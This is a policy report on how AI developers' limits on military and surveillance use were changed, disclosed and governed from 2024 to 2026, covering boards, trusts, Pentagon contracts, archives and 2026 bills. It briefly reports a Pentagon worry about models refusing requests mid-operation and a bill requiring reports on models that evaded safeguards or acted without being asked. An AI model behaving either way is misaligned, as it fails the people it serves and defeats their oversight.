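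| Nonprofit board | No public record | No public record |
| Safety and Security Committee | Did not yet have its current powers | No public record |

A resolution of 15 September 2024 gave the committee its current authority, eight months after OpenAI deleted the ban on "military and warfare", so the committee could not have used that authority to review the deletion.

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that most of the directors who had removed him then left. OpenAI changed its policy in January 2024, seven weeks after Altman's return. The remaining and new directors may have seen the new text, but nobody has reported that they did. Altman's return also showed that a board's legal power to remove a chief executive may be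 of little use if the staff and investors want him back.

It is also unclear whether the committee reviewed the 2026 agreement. In September, seven months after the deal, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the contract or had any input. The two groups follow OpenAI's governance closely but evidently could not find this out.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. It had also delayed others by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee can stop a release, but there is no public example of it changing a customer's permissions or the terms of a contract.

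It may also lack the time. Its members are part-time directors, and the audit found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant that the foundation leaves safety to the company. Still, his description was odd, because the foundation has the power to halt a release.

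The foundation's board would also have trouble acting as an outside check, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board. At the time of the audit, Kolter was the only one who did not. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

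### Anthropic's chief executive, board and trust

Amodei handled the negotiations with the Pentagon and signed Anthropic's refusal of 26 February 2026, in which he wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He mentioned neither the board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic had made an equally important decision earlier, when it offered to drop nearly all its other restrictions, and there is no public record of who approved that offer.

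Anthropic's formal structure became clearer when it sold shares to the public in November. The table shows the main powers set out in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for that sale, and what they mean for usage policy.

| Who | Formal power | Influence on usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | Indirect, by choosing directors and giving advice |
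| The seven co-founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes, which also elect the other directors | Indirect as shareholders, direct for those who run the company |
| Board of directors | Supervises management | Could presumably overrule management, but no known case |
| Executives and staff | Run the company | Write the policy, apply it and grant exceptions |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of general votes | Practically none |

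Anthropic's trust does not decide usage policy. The trust elects its directors but has no vote on other matters that go to shareholders generally. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gives the trustees no role in setting strategy or managing the company day to day. A ban on weapons software is arguably strategy, and a single government exception looks like day-to-day management, so the trustees cannot decide either one.

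Anthropic describes the trust as "advising the Board and leadership" on the benefits and risks of AI. A dispute that threatened billions of dollars in revenue would have been an obvious subject for that advice. Amodei may well have consulted the trustees in February, but neither he nor they have said so.

Trustees could use their power to replace directors to reverse a long-running policy, but the process would be much too slow to stop a contract that a company negotiates in a few days. A trustee who opposed a new exception for an intelligence agency would first have to hear about it, then persuade her fellow trustees to replace enough directors to change the board's position. The new board would then have to instruct the chief executive to withdraw the exception, or appoint a new chief executive.

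The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might have the most difficulty finding out that the company has made an exception to its use policy. As of 2023, they had a right to advance notice of certain important board actions that could materially affect the business, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Because the right covered board actions, it might not have applied to an exception that executives granted on their own.

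The trust has also not always held its majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October, before the share sale. The trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, who included Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei could have settled an even split over one of his own decisions.

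The trustees know something about defence. They include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist in a group of scientific advisers to the government, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees' independence is harder to assess. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later agreed to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, joining the management that the trust is meant to oversee from a distance.

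Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which would be a natural place to examine a military exception, but there is no public sign that the committee has considered one. As of October, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board, even on whether to release a dangerous model.

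Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. This benefits anyone who supports the two red lines, because outside investors unhappy about lost Pentagon revenue cannot vote Amodei out. But the same structure would protect the founders if they abandoned the red lines, and public shareholders who had bought shares partly because of the red lines could do nothing about it.

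### Google's reviewers and Alphabet's shareholders

Google's internal review is the only one with a documented refusal of military work after 2024. In February 2026, Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after an ethics review. It is much less clear who conducts these reviews now. WIRED reported that Google had split up its original review team, and Demis Hassabis referred in 2025 to "committees" that have not been clearly identified. There is no public record of a review of the classified agreement Google signed in April 2026.

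The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The committee met once that year, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Alphabet cited the new committee as a reason to reject a shareholder proposal that would have formally added AI oversight to the audit committee's duties. The board therefore claims to oversee AI, but there is no evidence that its directors have discussed weapons or surveillance.

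At an earlier annual meeting, some Alphabet shareholders asked the board for a report reassessing the company's support for military and "militarized policing" agencies. The proposal received 9.22% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Policies Regarding Military and Militarized Policing Agencies*. J. Weekly reported that it focused on Israel and Project Nimbus. A Google lawyer told the meeting that the report was unnecessary because the company already had "processes and principles" for work with governments. Google could change those principles without asking shareholders, as it did in February 2025.

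None of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet's meeting on 5 June 2026 was about military use. The closest were proposals on the board's oversight of AI, which got 3.73% of the vote, and on the use of data to train AI, which got 12.21%. Shareholders would have found it hard to challenge the classified agreement at the meeting, because Alphabet had published the agenda on 24 April, three days before Google signed.

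These percentages understate the support among ordinary shareholders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, control 52.7% of Alphabet's votes through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. A 2026 proposal on AI-generated misinformation received 9.26%, almost the same as the military proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that this was about 29% of the votes outside Class B. The military proposal may have had similar support, but it could not have passed without the founders' votes, even if every other shareholder had backed it. It also asked only for a report, so the board could have complied without ending any contracts.

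### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through shares with extra voting power. Investors keep objecting to such arrangements, and Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* covers votes on them at Alphabet and Meta. But a founder with a majority of the votes can defeat any proposal to remove that majority.

Zuckerberg can keep, change or drop Meta's limits on military use as long as he stays within the law, and the directors who might object depend on his votes for their seats. But other executives announced Meta's exceptions for governments, and it is unclear whether Zuckerberg or the board approved them.

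Even less is documented about how xAI makes these decisions. Elon Musk controls its parent company, SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite services to the Pentagon. Refusing a military use of Grok might put those much larger contracts at risk, which Musk would have to weigh. No outside shareholder could stop him from insisting on a limit, but there is no sign that he has done so.

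When a founder controls the company, it is easy to see who is ultimately responsible, but the founder seldom has to explain his decisions. Zuckerberg and Musk can make a decision in a conversation, while a chief executive who needs the board's approval has to give it reasons, which may later come out in a lawsuit, as some of OpenAI's internal discussions did.

### Employees as a check

Employees have very little formal power over these rules. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which have no votes. Anthropic's employees are a partial exception, since the company created a class of shares that lets them vote on "certain limited matters". There is no sign that usage policy is one of them. Employees can still object in public or resign, and some did both in 2026.

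Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a joint letter supporting the two limits that Anthropic was defending in its dispute with the Pentagon. A joint letter made sense because an executive who accepts a permissive contract can always argue that a competitor would have signed it anyway. Both companies still agreed to allow all lawful uses. OpenAI's contract did include a version of both limits, but it is impossible to tell whether the letter influenced that.

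Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the Pentagon agreement, objecting that the company had deliberated too little before making it. Altman had already conceded that the announcement was rushed. Her resignation is some evidence that OpenAI did not debate the agreement thoroughly, since a senior employee would probably have heard about such a debate, though she might not have known about a confidential board discussion.

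Google's staff have had much less success than in 2018, when their protest led the company not to renew its Project Maven contract. Google did not adopt Alex Turner's draft standard, and it has not met the Google DeepMind union's demand to restore the pledge on weapons.

Part of the reason may be that employees now know less about the military work. The engineers who objected to Maven could point to a particular program. An engineer who improves Gemini today is working on a product for hundreds of millions of people, and the Pentagon uses the same model on networks she cannot see. She can object to the contract in general, but she cannot easily show her colleagues that it has led to something they would all oppose.

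Speaking to outsiders also has risks. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

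The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. The reported dispute was about contact with an evaluator and had no known connection to military work, but it probably matters to anyone at OpenAI who is thinking of questioning a government contract. A company has good reasons to protect confidential information, and an employee who wanted to expose an undisclosed exception would almost certainly have to reveal some. If the exception covered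 classified work, she could face prosecution as well as dismissal.

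## What the public learned about each change, and how

The table lists the main changes to the companies' limits on military and surveillance work from 2024 to 2026. "Named" means the company's announcement mentioned the military or surveillance change.

| Change | Published | In force | Days of notice | Company announced it | Named | Reason given | Decision-maker named | Old version online | Who discovered it |
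|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deletes military ban | 10 Jan 2024 | 10 Jan 2024 | 0 | One line in its list of changes | No | Clearer text | No | Unclear | The Intercept |
| Anthropic's intelligence exceptions | June 2024 | Not stated | None | Yes | Yes | Uses such as fighting trafficking | No | Yes | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Meta's exception for US agencies | 4 Nov 2024 | Not stated | None | Yes | Yes | Competition with China | No | Policy text unchanged | Meta disclosed it |
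| Google deletes its pledge | 4 Feb 2025 | 4 Feb 2025 | 0 | Yes | No | Wider use of AI, global competition | No | Yes, in a 2018 post | Bloomberg |
| Anthropic's first rewrite | 15 Aug 2025 | 15 Sep 2025 | 31 | Yes | Police rules only | Clarity | No | Yes | The Verge, for weapons |
| Meta adds more allies | Sep 2025 | Not stated | None | Yes | Yes | US and allied security | No | Policy text unchanged | Meta disclosed it |
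| OpenAI requires approval | By 3 Oct 2025 | 29 Oct 2025 | At least 26 | One line in its list of changes | No | One policy for all products | No | Unclear | Visible in the new text |
| Anthropic allows cyber operations for agencies | 2026, through a lawsuit | By Jan 2026 | None | No | No | None | No | Never public | A court ruling |
| OpenAI's GenAI.mil deal | 9 Feb 2026 | Not stated | None | Yes | Yes | Support for national defence | No | Never public | OpenAI disclosed it |
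| OpenAI's classified deal | 28 Feb 2026, in part | 27 Feb 2026 | None | Yes | Yes | Calming the Pentagon dispute | Altman | Never public | OpenAI disclosed it |
| OpenAI's added surveillance terms | 2 Mar 2026 | Unclear | None | Yes | Yes | Clearer principles | Altman | Yes, in part | OpenAI disclosed it |
| Google's classified deal | 28 Apr 2026, by the press | 27 Apr 2026 | None | Only confirmed it | Not the terms | Joining other suppliers | No | Never public | The Information |
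| Other suppliers' classified deals | 1 May 2026 | Not stated | None | The Pentagon did | Only "lawful" use | Wider military use of AI | No | Never public | The Pentagon disclosed it |
| OpenAI's national security principles | July 2026 | Not stated | None | Yes | Yes | Transparency | No | No earlier version | OpenAI disclosed it |
| Anthropic's second rewrite | 8 Oct 2026 | 12 Nov 2026 | 35 | Yes | Yes | Clarity, new misuse | No | Yes | Anthropic disclosed it |
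| OpenAI's new approval terms | 21 Oct 2026 | 20 Nov 2026 | 30 | Yes | Yes | Clarity, existing principles | No | Yes | OpenAI disclosed it |

OpenAI and Google each deleted a limit without disclosing the change, and journalists found both deletions. But a company that doesn't mention a change hasn't necessarily loosened a rule. Anthropic left a new weapons clause out of its 2025 summary, and OpenAI left an approval requirement it added that October off its list of changes, though both changes made the rules stricter.

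AI developers now normally give advance notice of changes to their public policies. Anthropic and OpenAI gave at least 26 days' notice of all four rewrites since August 2025, and in October 2026 both named the military changes. However, no company has yet both given notice of a looser military or surveillance rule and described it as looser. Anthropic came closest in 2025, when it relaxed its police rules but said that nothing had changed. It is therefore unclear whether a company would still give notice and describe the change openly if it expected the change to be unpopular.

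The public usually learned about contracts after the parties had signed them. When the Pentagon announced its classified agreements in May 2026, The Decoder could report only that the other seven companies had "presumably" accepted the same terms as OpenAI (*Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first fighting force*).

The table names a decision-maker for only two changes, both times Altman. OpenAI described its national security principles as a "cross-company effort" and named David Kris, an outside expert, as a facilitator, but did not say who approved the text. The public learned some of the internal reasoning from the press. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI had deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept the GenAI.mil deal. Staff may therefore have influenced the deal's timing, though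 there is no sign that they changed its terms.

### The contract papers of September 2026

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from US federal agencies and sue if an agency withholds them. It applies to the government's copy of a contract, though not to companies themselves.

The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The pages cover the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and some later amendments. The Intercept reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published on 8 September 2026. The legal group posted the documents on its website, so readers can check the article against them.

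All four agreements provide for an exchange of information. The Pentagon may brief the companies on its missions, the threats it faces and its plans for AI, and may give them data for testing models on military tasks. The companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. They also comment on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of their own future models and join it in tabletop exercises, which are game-style simulations of real situations. Google was to report on how adversaries use AI and to hold seminars on "responsible AI".

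Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the companies and the Pentagon work together. She thought it cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. The papers don't really support that conclusion, since a company that knows more about military missions could also write better limits. Heidy Khlaaf, now at the AI Now Institute, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products.

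The exchange also mainly concerns developing and adopting AI, and the reported provisions don't require the Pentagon to tell a company how it later uses a model. Dario Amodei told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war.

### Embedded engineers and blacked-out sections

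The set includes one contract for classified networks, OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026. It provides for OpenAI to embed engineers with the military to help government staff use the system. OpenAI had already said that cleared engineers would help, but the amendment specifies that they may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands (the headquarters that direct US military operations).

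Other amendments added to what the Pentagon was buying. The public can't tell what else the companies agreed to build, because the government blacked out the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

The government also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. This may be the most important gap in the papers, because OpenAI had promised to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop", and the section might show what those researchers can see and whether they can stop a request. It might equally cover only the Pentagon's own supervision.

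The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI. This is only weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks. As of early December, there was no sign that it had released them.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents, an updated OpenAI contract labelled "P00003", requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

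The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final, signed contracts only, excluding drafts. None of the papers it received is labeled a draft. When The Intercept asked whether the document was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version.

The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant at the Pentagon, then suggested that the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was. He promised to explain fully how the Pentagon had come to release it, but later stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

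OpenAI's denial was much firmer. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said the Pentagon had proposed it in an early draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the phrase "does not appear in any active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if a superseded contract had contained it.

OpenAI's account is plausible. Successive drafts of an amendment can carry the same number, and the 6 February signature doesn't by itself show which draft the parties signed. The lawyer's first answer could have been a careless mistake. But it could also have been right, and outsiders can't check because neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the final text. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading on "Mission Models", and the government blacked out everything under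 it.

The phrase is ambiguous. Khlaaf thought it probably meant "little or no safeguards", but the Pentagon may only have wanted a model that didn't refuse ordinary military questions. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help The Intercept prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a military planner may have a lawful reason to ask for that help. Either way, the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, even if OpenAI refused.

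### The limits of information requests

Parts of the July 2025 agreements became public about 14 months after the Pentagon announced them. By then, the Pentagon had expanded its work with three of the companies and fallen out with the fourth.

Another lawsuit that September was mainly about delay. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) concerns the government's review of new AI models, not military contracts. On 7 August, the group had asked four agencies for records on the review's rules, legal authority and participants. It sued for faster processing, arguing that the records' value "is measured in weeks".

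An agency can also answer a records request and reveal almost nothing. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory released many fully redacted pages about generative AI research for which it had paid a company more than $100,000. The Intercept obtained more information, but the government still withheld the sections that would help most in judging OpenAI's limits.

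Court cases can reveal private terms sooner. In March 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that outsiders did not know how many of Anthropic's protections were in its contract. The California ruling in August partly answered this by describing Anthropic's separate usage policy for national security customers. But a court discusses only the terms that matter to the case, and most contracts never lead to a lawsuit.

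### Policy archives

A policy archive saves copies of a company's public terms so that readers can compare versions without relying on the company's own summary. This makes it especially useful for finding deletions. The Washington Post used an archived copy from five days earlier to confirm what Google had removed in February 2025.

Someone still has to read the comparison carefully. In an Open Terms Archive memo, Bai missed that OpenAI had deleted its ban and wrote that the new universal rules "integrated the preexisting restrictions".

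Commercial trackers automate more of this work. ConductAtlas stores each captured page with the time and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the copy. These captures are good evidence of the text of a company's page on a given day. The site's summaries are less reliable. According to a warning on the site, a model generates them and no person has read them.

ConductAtlas's records include trivial changes and mistakes. Its comparison of OpenAI's June and July 2026 policies marked two sentences as modified because straight apostrophes had become curly ones, though it correctly added that nothing material had changed (ConductAtlas, 2026). In February, it made a more serious error by recording the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation as a modification of Anthropic's usage policy, which Anthropic had not changed (ConductAtlas, 2026). It also treated the designation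 as official on 27 February, four days before Hegseth signed it.

Even a perfect archive would contain only public pages, so it could not show the terms of a government exception.

### Emails, indexes and stock market filings

Anthropic promises to email its customers about changes to its usage policy and four other documents, including its commercial terms. OpenAI offers a form for people who want to follow changes to its usage policies. These messages save readers from having to check the policy page, but they may also cover many other subjects. Anthropic's notice of its 2024 revision, *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, also covered its consumer terms and how long it keeps users' data. Neither company promises to tell the public when it grants a government exception or amends a government contract.

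Transparency indexes score companies on what they disclose. They are useful for comparing companies and identifying what they leave out, as Stanford CRFM did with Meta's largest government contracts. But they don't reveal what is in those contracts. A high score can also be misleading, because a company may earn credit for publishing a clear list of prohibited uses even if it has privately exempted an army from half of them.

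Stock market filings are more informative about money and control. Publicly traded companies must tell investors about matters that could significantly affect the business. Anthropic's filing, for example, shows who elects its directors. But an agreement worth up to $200 million is tiny for Alphabet, so the company may never mention it in a filing. If a contract is large enough to mention, the company will probably describe the revenue at stake and the risk of losing it, but it has much less reason to explain whether the customer may use the model to choose targets.

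## Whether companies, the military or legislators should set the limits

In 2026 a few executives and officials set most of the limits on military AI, in contracts that the public mostly can't read. The Pentagon, Anthropic and several legal scholars disagree about who should set those limits.

### The government's case

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, put his position to reporters in February, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Together with points from his later interviews, his argument is roughly this:

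1. Elected officials answer to voters for how the military uses force, and a software company does not.
2. Existing laws and regulations already limit surveillance and autonomous weapons.
3. A supplier that adds its own limits could cut off a tool in the middle of an operation.
4. Therefore the military should be free to use a model for anything the law allows.

Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks the Pentagon treated Anthropic far too harshly but agrees that the military should control how it uses its tools. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), he argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then decide which missions the jet could fly.

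Michael also thought exceptions to a ban could never cover everything. According to The Daily Wire, Anthropic offered exceptions for cases such as planning for a drone swarm or responding to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and Michael replied that he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next twenty years. This is a reasonable complaint about a contract full of exceptions, but it also weakens his claim that existing law is enough, because the legislators who wrote that law couldn't predict those uses either.

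He worried about interruptions partly because Claude was then the only model authorised for classified work. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), he recalled wondering what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during a fight. SecurityWeek reported that he told a podcast he needed a partner for autonomous systems "who's not going to wig out in the middle". An ordinary outage would have caused the same trouble as a refusal, though, and a second supplier helps with both; the Pentagon now has several.

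Critics object that the law lags behind what models make possible, and their best example is the purchased data that worried Anthropic. The NSA confirmed in 2024 that it buys browsing data, as Transformer noted. Congress failed to prohibit buying such records when nobody could analyse them on the scale needed to profile every resident, but it never voted to allow that profiling.

According to a New York Times account of the talks quoted by Transformer, Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but not on commercial data. Congress has written detailed rules for material collected under the act, while far fewer rules cover commercial data. Michael complained publicly that Anthropic wanted to stop the department from using any "PUBLIC" database, which he said would hurt military readiness.

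The regulations Michael cited on autonomous weapons are the Pentagon's own, so they are weak evidence that legislators have already settled the matter.

Michael's answer to all this is, "If Congress wants to act, great." That is consistent with his view of democracy, and he is right that a gap in the law doesn't by itself give Anthropic the authority to fill it. But until Congress acts, the Pentagon can do whatever the gap allows, so it has little reason to want the gap closed.

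### The companies' case

The argument for letting suppliers set limits is more modest than Michael's description of it:

1. A company may choose what it sells and on what terms.
2. A developer knows better than its customers where its model is unreliable.
3. Therefore a developer may refuse uses that it considers unsafe or wrong, and a government that disagrees should buy from someone else.

Rozenshtein accepts a company's right to refuse, provided that the company also accepts losing the government's business. "Neither side gets to conscript the other," he writes. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, says that companies know their systems in more detail than governments do and are often the quickest to introduce safeguards.

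The comparison with the F-35 partly supports the companies. Lockheed Martin doesn't choose the plane's missions, but a manufacturer does tell an air force how hard it can fly a plane before something breaks, and nobody calls this undemocratic. Dario Amodei's claim that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons is the same kind of warning. His objection to mass surveillance is different, because Claude is probably very good at combining records. Knowing the model well gives Anthropic no special authority on whether a government should use it that way, so this refusal depends almost entirely on the company's right to choose what it sells.

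A developer also knows its model better than it knows the people using it. The Internet Governance Project warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine, and points out that police who relied too much on facial recognition have arrested the wrong people. The Pentagon can observe whether officers properly check a model's list of targets, but Anthropic could not, because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts.

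An obvious objection to Anthropic setting the limits is that nobody elected it. Rozenshtein asks readers to imagine a more ordinary president in 2029 and a supplier such as xAI that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. People who admire Anthropic's red lines might then think differently about a supplier's right to refuse. Michael made a related complaint about Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic trains into its models, calling it a plot to "impose on Americans their corporate laws", according to Fortune (2026). A company can also loosen its limits as freely as it set them, as Google did when it removed a pledge that had stood for nearly seven years.

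Companies can reply that refusing a sale isn't governing if the Pentagon can buy another model, but in that case the refusal protects hardly anyone. OpenAI signed its classified deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Sam Altman told employees he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want", as Tillipman recounts. If the Pentagon can't buy another model, the refusal is effective, but the company then has something close to the veto that Michael complained about. A supplier's limit is therefore easiest to justify when the Pentagon has alternatives, which is also when the limit has the least effect.

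### The case for legislation

Rozenshtein's own conclusion is that neither side should be setting these rules:

1. Limits on surveillance and lethal force should bind every supplier and the government itself, whoever is in charge of them.
2. A company's policy or contract covers only that company's models, and the people who made it can change it.
3. A statute covers all suppliers, and only another vote in Congress can repeal it.
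4. Therefore Congress should set the limits.

Daniel Castro made a similar argument the day before Anthropic's deadline. According to a summary by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, he warned that threats against Anthropic would turn a contract negotiation into coercion, and argued that neither executive pressure nor private contracts should settle questions of surveillance and autonomous weapons.

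Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and under what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into them. Congress could also require reports on how the military uses AI.

Michael and Amodei largely agree that the limits belong in law. They disagree about what should happen until Congress changes the law, which could take years.

A statute can also be vague, and the executive usually interprets it first, often in secret, as the bulk collection of Americans' phone records showed. But courts can rule on a statute and members of Congress can hold hearings about it, while an outsider who suspects a breach of OpenAI's contract can do very little. That oversight only helps if Congress passes a law with definite limits, and the bills of 2026 are mixed in that respect.

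### The bills of 2026

Most of the proposals centred on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the Pentagon.

| Proposal | Main content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill | Conditions for autonomous weapons and military AI | Blocked from the Senate floor, but usable in talks with the House |
| Coons-Reed bill | Much the same conditions | Basis of the committee's text |
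| Kelly-Subramanyam bill | Human authority over lethal force | Largely absorbed into the committee's text |
| Gillibrand bill | Ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons | Ban left out of the committee's text |
| Schiff and Slotkin bills | Separate limits on autonomous weapons or military AI | Introduced |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Security reports from large AI contractors | Introduced |

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defense bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's Republican majority accepted language based on a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Senator Mark Kelly added the requirement that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*,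 2026).

The text repeats the Pentagon's existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but explains what a system must have to meet it:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the system
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target

The committee also wanted a register of failures and near misses, and a complete ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. An independent testing office would check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

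The committee's text does not ban autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. If Congress passed the text, lawmakers would be rejecting Anthropic's red line on weapons as a permanent rule but responding to the company's worry about unreliable models.

If it became law, the text could also strengthen OpenAI's contract. The contract's clause on autonomous weapons applies only where another rule requires human control, and the text would require supervision and manual control. But OpenAI says the contract applies the rules as they stood when it was signed. If so, a new law would bind the Pentagon without changing the contract.

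The committee did less about surveillance. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals, so contracts and the Pentagon's lawyers would probably still govern the use of purchased location data. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) also saw important gaps in the protection of civilians.

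Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a different kind of law in the autumn. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, Vincent (2026) explains in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their models' weights, the files that contain a trained model, and whether a model had evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would also have to report national security incidents such as theft within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities within seven days, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

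This would help with Michael's worry about unpredictable suppliers and would be much less intrusive than a supply-chain risk designation. But the companies would be giving the information to the Pentagon, and the bill's main provisions would not require the Pentagon to tell the companies or the public how it uses the models.

### The defence bill's status and the new Congress

The defence bill stalled over issues that had little to do with AI. Democrats blocked the Senate version in July because they opposed the war in Iran. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, mostly along party lines (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill. Trump had said he would sign nothing else until Congress sent him that bill.

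In September the watchdog group POGO expected the two chambers to begin negotiating a joint text and thought the Senate might rely on its committee's version. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still calling for strong AI provisions in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. On 12 November Democrats were trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel, Ioanes (2026) reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*. By early December there was no sign that Congress had passed a final bill, so the AI provisions were not law.

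Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The law firm WilmerHale predicted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that AI would top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

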